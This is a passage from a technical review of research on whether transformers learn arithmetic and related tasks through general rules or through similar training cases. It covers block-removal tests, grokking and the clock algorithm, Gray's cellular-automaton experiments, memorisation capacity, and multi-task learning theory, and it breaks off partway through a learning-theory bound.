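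The hundreds digit caused part of the trouble. In a sum of two-digit numbers, this digit is always 0 or 1 and only records a carry from the tens. Shintani found that a model trained on both layouts still used it as a carry marker in three-digit sums, instead of adding the hundreds. Extra training examples aimed at this mistake reduced it, but the same amount of ordinary extra data did not. The model had learned a method that worked for every sum in its training set but was not addition. A one-layer network is a poor guide to larger ones, but this result shows that missing facts can't account for every failure.

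*Too Big to Think* has the opposite problem, a test too hard to be informative. In that 2025 study, a small transformer trained on single-digit arithmetic could solve problems it had not seen, such as 5+7, but got 0% of additions right when the numbers ranged up to 19. The researchers conclude that it had not learned a general procedure. That is surely correct, but single-digit sums don't show how to add a column of tens, so the training data contained little evidence of the rule.

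### Larger models

Hu and colleagues repeated the block test on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. They used base-9 addition and started from random weights so that the model couldn't draw on sums from earlier training. It got 30.2% of the block right, compared with 92% of the test sums in a random split. Missing facts can't explain a gap this large, because the block removes only one column fact, 5+5+1, and a column adder without it could still do 405 of the 441 sums.

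At 92%, such a large model seemed to be overfitting on so few sums, so the researchers extended the range to 700 and removed a block with a side of 140. The model now scored 100% on a random split but still failed on much of the block, usually when both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds place. For example, it correctly answered 788 for 400+388 but gave 500 for 400+400, which is 800 in base 9. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model was misled because 388 and 400 look far apart, although they are consecutive in base 9.

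A simpler explanation may be that the training set had no pairs with a 4 in both hundreds places. The held-out block ran from 341 to 516 in base 9, so it contained all of those pairs, while many pairs with a 4 and a 3 in the hundreds places stayed in the training set. The training set did include 4+4 in the other columns, but the model apparently couldn't apply it to the hundreds column. Learning the addition facts separately for each column takes a longer list for longer numbers and an infinite list for numbers of any length, so it is not rule-based reasoning by Hu and colleagues' definition.

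The result was different when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary Llama-2-7B, which had already trained on a large amount of text. Accuracy showed no obvious hole but dipped along diagonal bands, both inside and outside the block. They concede that this isn't evidence of case-based reasoning, but they don't accept it as evidence of rules either, because the model may have relied on cases other than the neighbouring sums or met base-9 addition in its earlier training. The model also did worse on longer numbers, getting 92% of four-digit sums right, 74% of five-digit sums and 51% of six-digit sums. A rule user who slips at a constant rate per digit would also get worse, but would fall only from 92% at four digits to about 88% at six.

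They then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1+8=10 became B+I=BA. The model again learned its training examples almost perfectly, but the hole came back. A learner that works out the rule from examples should succeed with either set of symbols. Hu and colleagues infer that training on text had taught Llama-2 patterns that suit familiar digits, not a general ability to learn rules. At the least, its success with digits depended on how the sums were written.

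GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, came close to passing. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base-9 addition of numbers up to 700, leaving out a 300-by-300 block of pairs, or 18.5% of the total. It got 97.5% of the block right, compared with almost 100% when the left-out pairs were chosen at random. The researchers still call this case-based reasoning because of a small patch of errors in the block. That seems too strict, since their definition says only that removing the examples should not severely affect the performance of a model that uses rules.

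The score is more impressive because about 65% of the pairs in the block have hundreds digits that never occur together in that column outside the block. A model that needed training examples of each combination in its own column, as the Llama-2 trained from scratch seemed to, would have failed on most of the block. However, GPT-3.5 had presumably learned a good deal of ordinary addition beforehand, and some facts, such as 3+4=7, are the same in base 9.

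Hu and colleagues also tested in-context learning, using a later version of GPT-3.5 and sums of three-digit numbers in base 9. The model got about 9% right without examples. They then gave it ten worked examples, five chosen at random and five that differed from the question in a single digit. They hid every possible combination of examples within each group and measured how much accuracy fell. The similar examples contributed far more than the random ones in all 14 sums they tried.

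They take this to mean that the model uses shortcuts from similar cases instead of extracting the rule. But each example came with a scratchpad, and an example that differs from the question in a single digit contains most of the column steps needed for the answer. A model that used the examples for column facts would also benefit more from similar ones. The researchers had also picked the 14 sums because examples in the prompt helped a great deal with them.

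### Matching pieces of a calculation

Before the block test, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by recognising pieces of earlier calculations. The paper drew each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate result is a node, with arrows from the results it depends on. To work out 7×49, for instance, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, for an answer of 343. The 34 and everything that leads to it form a subgraph. The same subgraph appears inside 27×49, so a model trained on one problem could reuse that piece in the other.

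Dziri and colleagues counted how often the subgraphs in a model's working had appeared in its training data. For multiplication, and for a puzzle about choosing non-adjacent numbers with the highest total, subgraphs in the working for correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those in the working for wrong answers. This is only a correlation, and the more frequent subgraphs may simply be easier. Hu and colleagues make a similar point when arguing for their removal test.

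A model can also recognise a piece of a calculation without reasoning from cases. A subgraph with one step, such as 7×9=63, is a unit rule that any pupil has to memorise. A model starts to rely on cases when it needs to have seen longer pieces, because the number of possible pieces grows quickly with their length.

Other results from *Faith and Fate* suggest that the models needed more than unit rules. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the kinds it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on more complex ones. Scratchpads didn't prevent this, and neither did training long after accuracy had levelled off. The extra training was meant to produce grokking, a late jump in accuracy on held-out examples. When the models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, 82.3% of the correct answers followed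 working that contained at least one mistake. Those answers can't have come from carrying out the written steps correctly, and Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models remembered them from their original training.

The drop in accuracy on harder problems doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the correct rule, because a model that follows the rule but sometimes slips would also do worse on longer problems. Dziri and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, small errors at each step make a wrong final answer almost certain as the number of steps grows. If a model gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, and one error is enough to spoil the answer, it gets n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step would get 100 steps right only 37% of the time.

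### A different architecture

*FANformer* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the remaining examples contain enough information to solve the problems inside the block, even though ordinary transformers fail there, at least for two of the tasks. Dong, Li and colleagues changed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the others, so that some of the input passes through sines and cosines. These functions repeat at regular intervals, and the change was meant to make repeating patterns easier to learn.

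Dong and colleagues compared their model, FANformer-1B, with OLMo-1B, a standard transformer of the same size, on modular addition and linear regression. Both models had already trained on text, FANformer-1B on about half as much. They removed the same block of 441 pairs and fine-tuned each model for 500 passes through the data. Both models learned the training examples almost perfectly. OLMo-1B had a hole where accuracy fell to nearly zero, while FANformer-1B had no obvious hole on either task.

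Dong and colleagues say that their model has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. It also had an obvious advantage on modular addition, because the answers start again from zero every 113 and sines and cosines suit such repetition. Linear regression is a better test, though not completely neutral, since the last digit of a number repeats every ten. The result is best understood as evidence about inductive bias, because both networks had the same fine-tuning examples and the one with a more suitable design filled in the missing block. It doesn't show that FANformer-1B would fill in a different block, or do plain addition with numbers longer than those it trained on.

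### What about newer models?

These models are all small or old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 were in use by 2023, and the two networks in the FANformer comparison have about a billion weights each. Nobody appears to have published results of the block test on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The test would be difficult to do properly because such a model's original training data includes a vast number of sums that outside researchers can't remove.

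De Leeuw et al. (2025) write in *Semantic Deception* that studies of addition in language models have found evidence for both generalisation and memorisation. They regard five-digit addition as a simple task for the best models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, describes two competing accounts of how a model adds internally. In one, the model adds digit by digit and tracks carries. In the other, it combines many narrow heuristics, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the numbers.

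A network may be able to use both cases and rules. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small language models from scratch on four-digit addition, with some wrong answers mixed into the training data. The models memorised the wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly. The paper also found that the general mechanism for adding was still active when a model gave a memorised wrong answer, and that producing the memorised answer depended on this mechanism.

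## Can a transformer learn a rule that its training cases do not show?

A small transformer can learn such a rule if the training data contains indirect evidence of it. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers that correctly filled in a missing part of a rule, where any prediction from similar examples would have been wrong. Many runs failed, though, and the result is only weak evidence about large language models. Other small networks learn a general procedure for modular addition from a random sample of sums, but make mistakes when a whole block of sums is missing from the training data.

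### Addition on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 8+6=2 (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). A network can memorise the sums in its training set, and small transformers often do this first. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that such networks got all their training sums right early on, did badly on new sums for a long time, and then quite suddenly got nearly all of those right too. They named this grokking, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits them with the first account of it.

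Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of a one-layer transformer after grokking and worked out how it was adding. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises the procedure, which has three steps. On a twelve-hour clock they would go like this:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. It stores an angle as a cosine and a sine.
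2. It adds the angles with a trigonometric identity, cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. The matching identity for the sine gives 0.87. Together these describe an angle of 60°.
3. It rotates the result back by the angle of each possible answer and takes the cosine as that answer's score. The answer 2 is at 60°, so it scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

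The network never has to work out 14 and subtract 12, because the angles wrap around by themselves.

With only one circle, the right answer scores barely higher than its neighbours. On a clock with 113 numbers, they would score 0.998 and the right answer 1. A second circle, on which each number is 150° further round instead of 30°, widens the gap considerably. In the twelve-hour example, the right answer scores 2 across both circles, and the highest-scoring wrong answers get 1. Trained networks seem to rely on a few such circles. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes small models trained on modular arithmetic whose solution still worked when the researchers kept only five repeating patterns in part of the network's activity. The models also needed these patterns to perform well.

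This procedure is rule-based by Hu and colleagues' definition. For a clock with 59 numbers, the network needs 59 angles, one for each number, whereas the full table has 3,481 sums.

Some networks learn modular addition with a different algorithm, which *The Clock and the Pizza* calls Pizza. The paper shows that changing a network's width or attention strength can change which of the two algorithms it learns. Networks often run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. High accuracy on new sums therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned, or whether it has learned that algorithm exactly.

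The delay before a network generalises can depend on the training settings and on how success is measured. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) places grokking between settings in which a network only memorises and settings in which it generalises promptly, and reports that better training settings can remove the delay. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the measured delay can change if a network counts as successful at 99% accuracy instead of 95%.

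### Removing a block from the clock

Nanda and colleagues' result seems to contradict the finding that transformers do arithmetic from cases, so Hu and colleagues also ran their block test on grokking. They used the code and settings from *The Clock and the Pizza*, with a one-layer transformer and a clock of 59 numbers. With those settings, a network trained on a random 80% of the sums gets all the others right. Hu and colleagues instead trained five networks on about 92% of the sums, leaving out a block of side 16 in the middle of the table. Accuracy on the left-out sums rose after the networks had fitted their training data, as in grokking, but it stayed well below training accuracy, and holes of low accuracy remained in the block.

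Missing facts can't explain these holes, though they could explain some of the column-addition results. Each number is a single token here, so there are no columns and no carries. The number 29, in the middle of the block, still appears in training with 42 possible partners on each side of the plus sign. A network that had learned the right angle for every number would add the pairs inside the block as well as any others.

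Hu and colleagues conclude that even the ability to learn a systematic algorithm may depend on seeing similar cases. That seems right for these networks. But Hu and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment, so we don't know whether the networks learned slightly wrong angles, an imperfect mixture of algorithms or something else. The remaining sums probably contain enough information to learn the rule, as FANformer's success on modular addition suggests.

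### How long the delay lasts

The length of the delay depends on how many different examples the network gets and on how easily it can find the rule in them. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n*+1. The networks read and wrote the digits of whole numbers up to 200,000 in various bases.

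In the two bases where Gomezjurado Gonzalez compared the timing, 6 and 8, every network fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. With enough different numbers to train on, it reached 90% accuracy on new ones at about the same time. With fewer, accuracy rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or never reached 90% in the 30,000 steps allowed. The number needed varied greatly between bases:

| Base | Training numbers needed for 90% accuracy (two runs) | Does a digit's outgoing carry depend on the incoming one? |
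|---|---|---|
| 6 | 417 and 402 | never |
| 12 | 1,764 and 1,638 | never |
| 24 | 2,047 and 2,003 | never |
| 16 | 5,115 and 5,812 | for some digits |
| 8 | 5,934 and 6,523 | for some digits |
| 2 | 7,451 and 7,207 | for some digits |

Computing 3*n*+1 means tripling each digit from right to left, adding the incoming carry and passing a new carry on. In base 6, the digit 4 always produces a carry of 2, whatever carry comes in. In base 8, the digit 5 produces a carry of 1 if nothing comes in and 2 if a carry does, so in a row of fives the last digit can affect the first. Gomezjurado Gonzalez recorded a prediction before training that bases without such chains would need fewer numbers, and all three planned comparisons came out that way. When she replaced 3*n*+1 with 5*n*+1, bases 10 and 20 became the easy ones and base 6 needed about 10,000 numbers. Base 6's advantage with 3*n*+1 therefore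 comes from how the carries work, not from the base being easier in itself.

With three possible carries, there are only 18 unit rules (combinations of digit and carry) in base 6 and 24 in base 8, and a thousand training numbers should contain each of them many times. But a network can work out the carry from the neighbouring digit in base 6, while in base 8 it may have to follow a chain of digits. So even when the training set contains every fact the network needs, it may need many more examples to learn them.

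The test numbers were chosen at random, so this was not a removal test. But the 417 numbers were spread over a range of 200,000, so the nearest one to a test number was typically more than a hundred away. A network that could only interpolate between whole numbers would have had few nearby examples to use.

It is less clear what the network learns during the delay before it generalises. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took the half of a base-8 network that reads the input, froze its weights and trained a new output half on the same 1,000 numbers. Accuracy reached 96%, compared with 27% when the frozen half had random weights. She concludes that the network builds useful features during the delay. However, she froze that half after 500,000 steps, and the original network had generalised at around step 44,000. When she froze it earlier and trained each new output half for only 1,000 steps, accuracy was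 30% for a network frozen at step 2,000, 33% at step 10,000, 60% at step 50,000 and 93% at step 200,000. Much of the improvement therefore came after the delay, though this comparison used only one run.

### A rule with one entry missing

Gray's experiment tests directly whether a transformer can go beyond similar cases. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. In the main version, a cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours'. It becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule is an XOR, or "exclusive or", and eight entries describe it completely:

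| Left, centre, right | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gray hid one entry at a time. If the hidden entry is 110, that pattern still appears in the rows that the network reads, but the training algorithm ignores the network's prediction for each cell where it occurs, so the network never learns directly whether 0 or 1 was right.

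A learner that relies on similar cases will get this entry wrong. The three patterns that differ from 110 in one place are 010, 100 and 111, and all of them give 1, while the correct answer is 0. This happens with every entry, because changing one cell always changes whether the number of 1s is odd. Gray turns this into a proof. Let *w*(1), *w*(2) and *w*(3) be the weights that a learner gives to patterns differing in one, two and three places. The support for the correct answer is then

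$$-3w(1)+3w(2)-w(3)$$

because three patterns at distance one oppose it, three at distance two favour it and the one at distance three opposes it. As long as closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones, this total can't be positive. For example, if similarity falls to a tenth with each difference, the exemplar formula gives the correct answer a probability of 0.03/0.331, or about 9%. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

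The transformer can still find the answer because it has to predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions for one step as the input for the next. A mistake on a hidden entry therefore causes mistakes elsewhere. Here is part of a row, with 0s on both sides, and what happens if the network wrongly believes that 110 gives 1:

| | Correct | With the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
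| Step 1 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 **1** 1 0 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 **0** **0** 1 1 0 |

The training algorithm does not penalise the mistake at step 1, but it penalises both mistakes at step 2 because those cells come from patterns that Gray did not hide. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps always contain enough information to work out the hidden values and that one step never does. The title's "never seen" is therefore a little strong, since the missing entry can be worked out from the examples even though they never show it.

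### How often it worked

Success was far from reliable. Gray counted a run as successful if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cells right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Rule and training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| XOR, 50 epochs, each of the eight entries hidden in turn | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, 220 epochs, the six entries that had always failed | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D, four steps, predictions passed on as probabilities | 10 of 10 |
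| Rule D, four steps, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, one step only | 0 of 10 |

In the longer XOR runs, four of the entries succeeded every time, while one of the other two succeeded in three runs out of ten and the other in four. The comparison between one step and several used Rule D, which has a five-cell neighbourhood and 32 entries, of which Gray hid eight. The proof about similarity doesn't cover Rule D, but the comparison shows how much the indirect signal matters. With one step, accuracy on the hidden cells was 63.1%, about what the network would get by always giving the most common answer.

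Passing on probabilities lets the training algorithm trace a later mistake smoothly back to the prediction that caused it. This made success much more likely but was not essential. On another rule, training with rounded predictions succeeded in 10 of 60 runs in which a vote of the three nearest patterns would have been wrong.

With the XOR rule, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near 0% until the network got about 85% of the other cells right, then rose sharply in the runs that succeeded. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the network must have been giving the wrong answer that interpolating from neighbouring entries would produce. It seems to have interpolated until training on the indirect evidence changed its behaviour. The delayed rise resembles grokking, but Gray notes that the network can't have memorised the hidden outputs first, since it never received them.

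Gray also fitted a polynomial to two networks that got every hidden cell right, and presents the perfect fit as confirmation that they compute XOR. The fit adds little evidence, because such a polynomial can reproduce any table with eight entries. The networks might equally have learned eight separate facts, inferring the eighth from its consequences, without learning that all eight depend on whether the number of 1s is odd. That would still be rule-based reasoning by Hu and colleagues' definition, with eight unit rules, but it is a more modest achievement than learning the pattern behind them.

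### Chains of operators

Language models normally train by predicting each token from the correct preceding text, not from their own earlier predictions, so one mistake doesn't spread to the next step. Gray therefore tried a second task with this kind of training. The network receives five whole numbers, such as 13, 10, 18, 23 and 32. It has to work out which two operations turn the first three numbers into the fourth, then apply the second operation to the result of the first operation and the fifth number. Here the operations are XOR and OR, applied to the numbers in binary. 13 XOR 10 is 7, and 7 OR 18 is 23. The network should write both operations and the working, ending with 7 OR 32 = 39.

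Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs. Gray removed each pair from training in turn and tested the network on it. The networks got 88–94% right on pairs they had trained on and averaged 41.8% on the missing pair, with averages for individual pairs ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. Predicting from the nearest training examples scored zero on every pair, and the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. When Gray left out the intermediate results, accuracy on the four pairs he examined closely fell to between about a fifth and three-fifths of what it had been.

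These scores are clearly higher than those of similarity-based methods in Gray's comparisons, though he has not proved that such methods must fail on this task. They are also well below what someone using the rules would score. Gray wrote a program that estimates each operation's table from the training chains and then tries every pair. It scored at least 99% on the seven missing pairs for which he lists results, so the training data again contained the necessary information, but the transformer used only part of it.

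Gray presents his single-author preprint as an existence proof. It counts against the claim that transformers can only interpolate, however they are trained, but it does not show that any particular language model does more than interpolate. He suggests that rules may be easier to recover in subjects with many connected facts, because each fact constrains the others. His results on Rule D are consistent with this. The network succeeded in all ten runs when he hid 14 of the 32 entries, but in none when he hid 16.

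### Helices and heuristics in language models

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models disagree about how the models add. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models use a "bag of heuristics", the narrow kind described earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), argue that GPT-J and two other models use a version of the Clock procedure.

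In their account, a model represents each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. When GPT-J adds two numbers, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the question. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine adjustable numbers described the model's internal state better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

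Later work has found similar structure elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that use repeating patterns to compute a sum, and reports that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts. But the researchers had to amplify these features strongly to change the model's answers, which they take as a sign that later parts of the model also contribute. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews further studies, including one that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and another that found that errors in very long sums tend to be off by one, because small inaccuracies push a carry across the boundary between two digits. These errors look more like slips in carrying out a procedure than like a missing rule.

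A helix does not prove that a model uses the Clock procedure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in what they have learned. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether circles appeared depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. When an answer took up several three-digit tokens, the model had to solve a modular sum for each token and developed circles. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and the representation varied with the training algorithm.

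The two accounts may also overlap. A neuron that responds to one position on a circle with ten steps would fire whenever the answer ends in, say, 3. Researchers could describe it either as part of a trigonometric circuit or as a heuristic about last digits.

Neither account shows whether a model depends on particular cases. Finding out would require a removal test, like the one in which Hu and colleagues' clock networks failed on cases left out of training.

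### Rules with exceptions

A network may also need to learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it, as English speakers do with "jumped" and "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when one network can do both. In the model, each example is a list of *d* random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a fixed rule sets the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. For the remaining fraction ε, called "facts", a coin toss sets the label. The learner isn't told which examples are facts.

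The learner has to label new examples by the rule and also recall the random labels of the facts it has seen. Farné and colleagues point out that the training data are the same as in the usual theory of noisy labels, where the learner can safely ignore the noise. In this task, a learner that knew only the rule would get half the facts wrong.

The simplest learner, which can only take a weighted sum itself, can't do both jobs well. If its weights match the rule, it has no room left for the facts. Farné and colleagues then analysed kernel regression, which predicts a label by adding up weighted similarities to the training examples. In their analysis, only two properties of the similarity measure matter. One, μ₁, reflects how well it captures simple weighted sums and so helps with the rule. The other, μ⋆, reflects everything more complicated and helps with memorising. When the learner minimises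 squared error, the best balance is

$$\left(\frac{\mu_\star}{\mu_1}\right)^2=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1$$

The right-hand side is about 0.94 when a tenth of the examples are facts and about 1.45 when a fifth are, so more facts require more capacity to memorise. The balance doesn't depend on the number of examples. At this setting the learner recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any learner of this type can. If μ⋆ is larger, it still recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. If μ⋆ is smaller, it can match the best performance on the rule only with a penalty on large weights, which makes it forget some facts. With the hinge loss, another common measure of error, no setting achieves both optima exactly.

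Even the best possible learner can make many errors when data are scarce. When a tenth of the examples are facts and there are 2.2 examples for each of the *d* dimensions, it mislabels 20.1% of new examples, while the best kernel learner with squared error mislabels 20.8%. The gap widens with more data. To cut its errors to a tenth, the kernel learner eventually needs a hundred times as many examples, while the best possible learner needs ten times as many.

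Kernel regression is one of the methods that Gray proved must fail on XOR. It succeeds here because the rule is much smoother, so similar examples usually have the same label. A learner can therefore "learn the rule" in Farné and colleagues' sense while working entirely from stored cases.

They also tested image networks that were not transformers. The networks had to learn to tell cats from dogs and also to memorise random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars, a fifth of the training set. A four-layer network did both well, and the version that was best at cats and dogs still gave every car its training label. With a two-layer network, some trade-off between the two tasks remained. But this is easier than learning "went", because the cars were a separate kind of picture, to which the rule about cats and dogs didn't apply. "Went" is an exception that looks like any other verb, so the network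 has to learn not to apply a rule that would otherwise fit.

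## Why might training on many tasks favour rules?

Training on many tasks could push a network towards rules in three ways. A cue in the wording of one task tends to fail in others, storing every example takes up more and more of the network, and tasks with something in common need fewer examples each. All three arguments have gaps, the most serious being that a network can learn a separate solution for each task if the input identifies the task. Researchers can prevent this by designing tasks that contradict each other, and small transformers trained on such tasks combine familiar parts in new ways.

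### Cues that work in only one task

Suppose a network learns to answer yes-or-no questions, and in one task a certain word goes with the right answer 90% of the time. A network trained on that task alone can do well by looking for the word. If we add nine tasks of the same size in which the word is unrelated to the answer, using it gives the right answer half the time in those tasks and only 54% of the time across all ten. A method that solves all ten tasks would reduce the training error far more, so we'd expect training to favour it. This seems to be the reasoning behind Hu, Kang and colleagues' remark about overfitting to a single task's text.

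The argument fails if the tasks share the cue. If the word goes with the right answer 90% of the time in every task, it still does so 90% of the time overall, and adding tasks strengthens the shortcut because ten times as many examples now support it. Language tasks could easily share cues, for instance if people write them to the same template.

It also fails if the network can recognise the one task where the word works, because the network can then use the word in that task and ignore it in the others. Even a network that ignores the word in every task may still reason from cases.

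### The cost of storing cases

A network has limited room for memorised examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying each token takes 11 bits, so each sequence held 704 bits of information. The researchers then calculated how many of those bits the trained model would save if it were used to compress the sequences.

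As they added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off. A model with 1.06 million weights levelled off at 3.75 million bits, enough for about 5,300 sequences. Models averaged 3.5 bits per weight, or 3.8 when each weight had twice the precision. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored knowledge and found a lower figure, 2 bits per weight.

The GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues trained on addition had more than enough capacity to memorize every sum. At 3.5 bits per weight, its 124 million weights could hold about 430 million bits. Storing each answer as an arbitrary number from 0 to 198 takes 7.6 bits, so all 10,000 sums take about 76,000. The 200 facts of column addition take fewer than 900 bits, but limited capacity did not force GPT-2 to learn them instead. It would have run out of capacity only after memorizing about 25 million five-digit sums.

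For general text, however, Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, the text would contain more than 500 times as much information as the model could store.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how training on many tasks might favour rules. Suppose each task has 10,000 training examples with 8-bit answers. A general procedure takes 100,000 bits to store, plus 1,000 bits for the details of each task. The network has a million weights, so it can store about 3.5 million bits.

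| Number of tasks | Memorising every answer (bits) | One procedure shared by all tasks (bits) | A separate procedure for each task (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 2 | 160,000 | 102,000 | 202,000 |
| 43 | 3,440,000 | 143,000 | 4,343,000 |
| 100 | 8,000,000 | 200,000 | 10,100,000 |

With one task, memorising the examples takes less capacity than learning a procedure. With two or more tasks that share a procedure, learning it takes less capacity than memorising, and the difference grows with each added task. If each task needs its own procedure, memorising still takes less capacity however many tasks there are. Having several tasks isn't essential, since doubling the examples of a single task would also make its procedure take less capacity than memorising.

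The network has room to memorise up to 43 tasks. Between 2 and 43 tasks, fitting the training data does not by itself favour the solution that needs less capacity, so the argument holds only if something else in training does.

### Why training might prefer the cheaper solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay supplies this reward. Weight decay is a common penalty on large weights. With it, the training algorithm minimises

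$$\text{prediction error}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets its training examples right, it can reduce the prediction error further by becoming more confident, which normally takes larger weights. The penalty pushes the other way. If two mechanisms inside the network both fit the training data, the penalty therefore favours the one that achieves the same confidence with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call that mechanism more efficient.

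A memorising mechanism should become less efficient with every example it has to store, while a general one can handle new examples without changing. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers, using addition on a clock with 113 numbers. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that had learned the trigonometric procedure did not.

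Below a critical training set size, memorising should therefore be the more efficient solution, and a network that has learned the general procedure should switch to memorising if its training set shrinks enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". The strength of the weight decay made hardly any difference to the final accuracy, as the theory predicted.

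The switch isn't always complete. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 sums, somewhat above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums, including one that reached 83%. Varma and colleagues interpret such results as a mixture of memorising and the general procedure.

This is good evidence that more data can lead a network to a general solution, at least in this setting. But Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay. They suspect that the training algorithm has other tendencies with a similar effect. They also point out that clock addition is unusual because it has one clearly efficient solution and one clearly inefficient one, with nothing in between. A language model needs mechanisms for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably vary widely in efficiency.

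Varma and colleagues varied how many sums the networks trained on, not which ones. A network trained on a large set may still not learn a rule that covers what the set leaves out. Hu and colleagues' clock networks, for example, made mistakes in the missing block.

Having too little capacity to store every example doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a rule either. Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text and found that performance on new text began to improve only once the training set exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store each example separately has to share information between examples, but it could also do this by interpolating. For example, a network could store only the 400 two-digit sums in which both numbers are multiples of five, and work out nearly all the others from those.

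### What learning theory guarantees

Mathematical work on multi-task learning addresses a different question, which is how many examples each task needs. Caruana (1997) gave a network extra outputs for related tasks to improve its performance on one main task. Baxter, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), focused more on tasks the learner had not yet seen. He assumed an "environment" of related tasks, such as recognising each character in a script. A preprocessing step that straightens tilted characters helps with all of these tasks, and a learner trained on many characters might discover such a step by itself.

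For neural networks that share features between tasks, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than

$$a+\frac{b}{T}$$

up to a constant factor. *T* is the number of tasks, *a* is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and *b* measures the complexity of the possible sets of features. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000, and we ignore the constant, one task alone needs 10,100 examples, ten tasks need 1,100 each and a hundred need 200 each.

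Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, proved a bound on the error itself. In their set-up, all tasks share a representation *h*, which turns an input into a list of features, and each task *t* has its own predictor *f*ₜ, which turns those features into an answer. The learner sees *n* examples of each of *T* tasks and picks the representation and predictors that fit them best. With probability at least 1 − δ,

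$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{avg}}-\mathcal{E}^{*}_{\text{avg}}\;\le\;\frac{c_1 L\,G}{nT}+\frac{c_2\,Q\,\sup_{h}\lVert h(\bar{X})\rVert}{n\sqrt{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}}$$

The left-hand side is the learner's average error on new examples of the *T* tasks, minus the lowest average that any permitted representation and predictors could achieve. The three terms on the right limit how large that difference can be:

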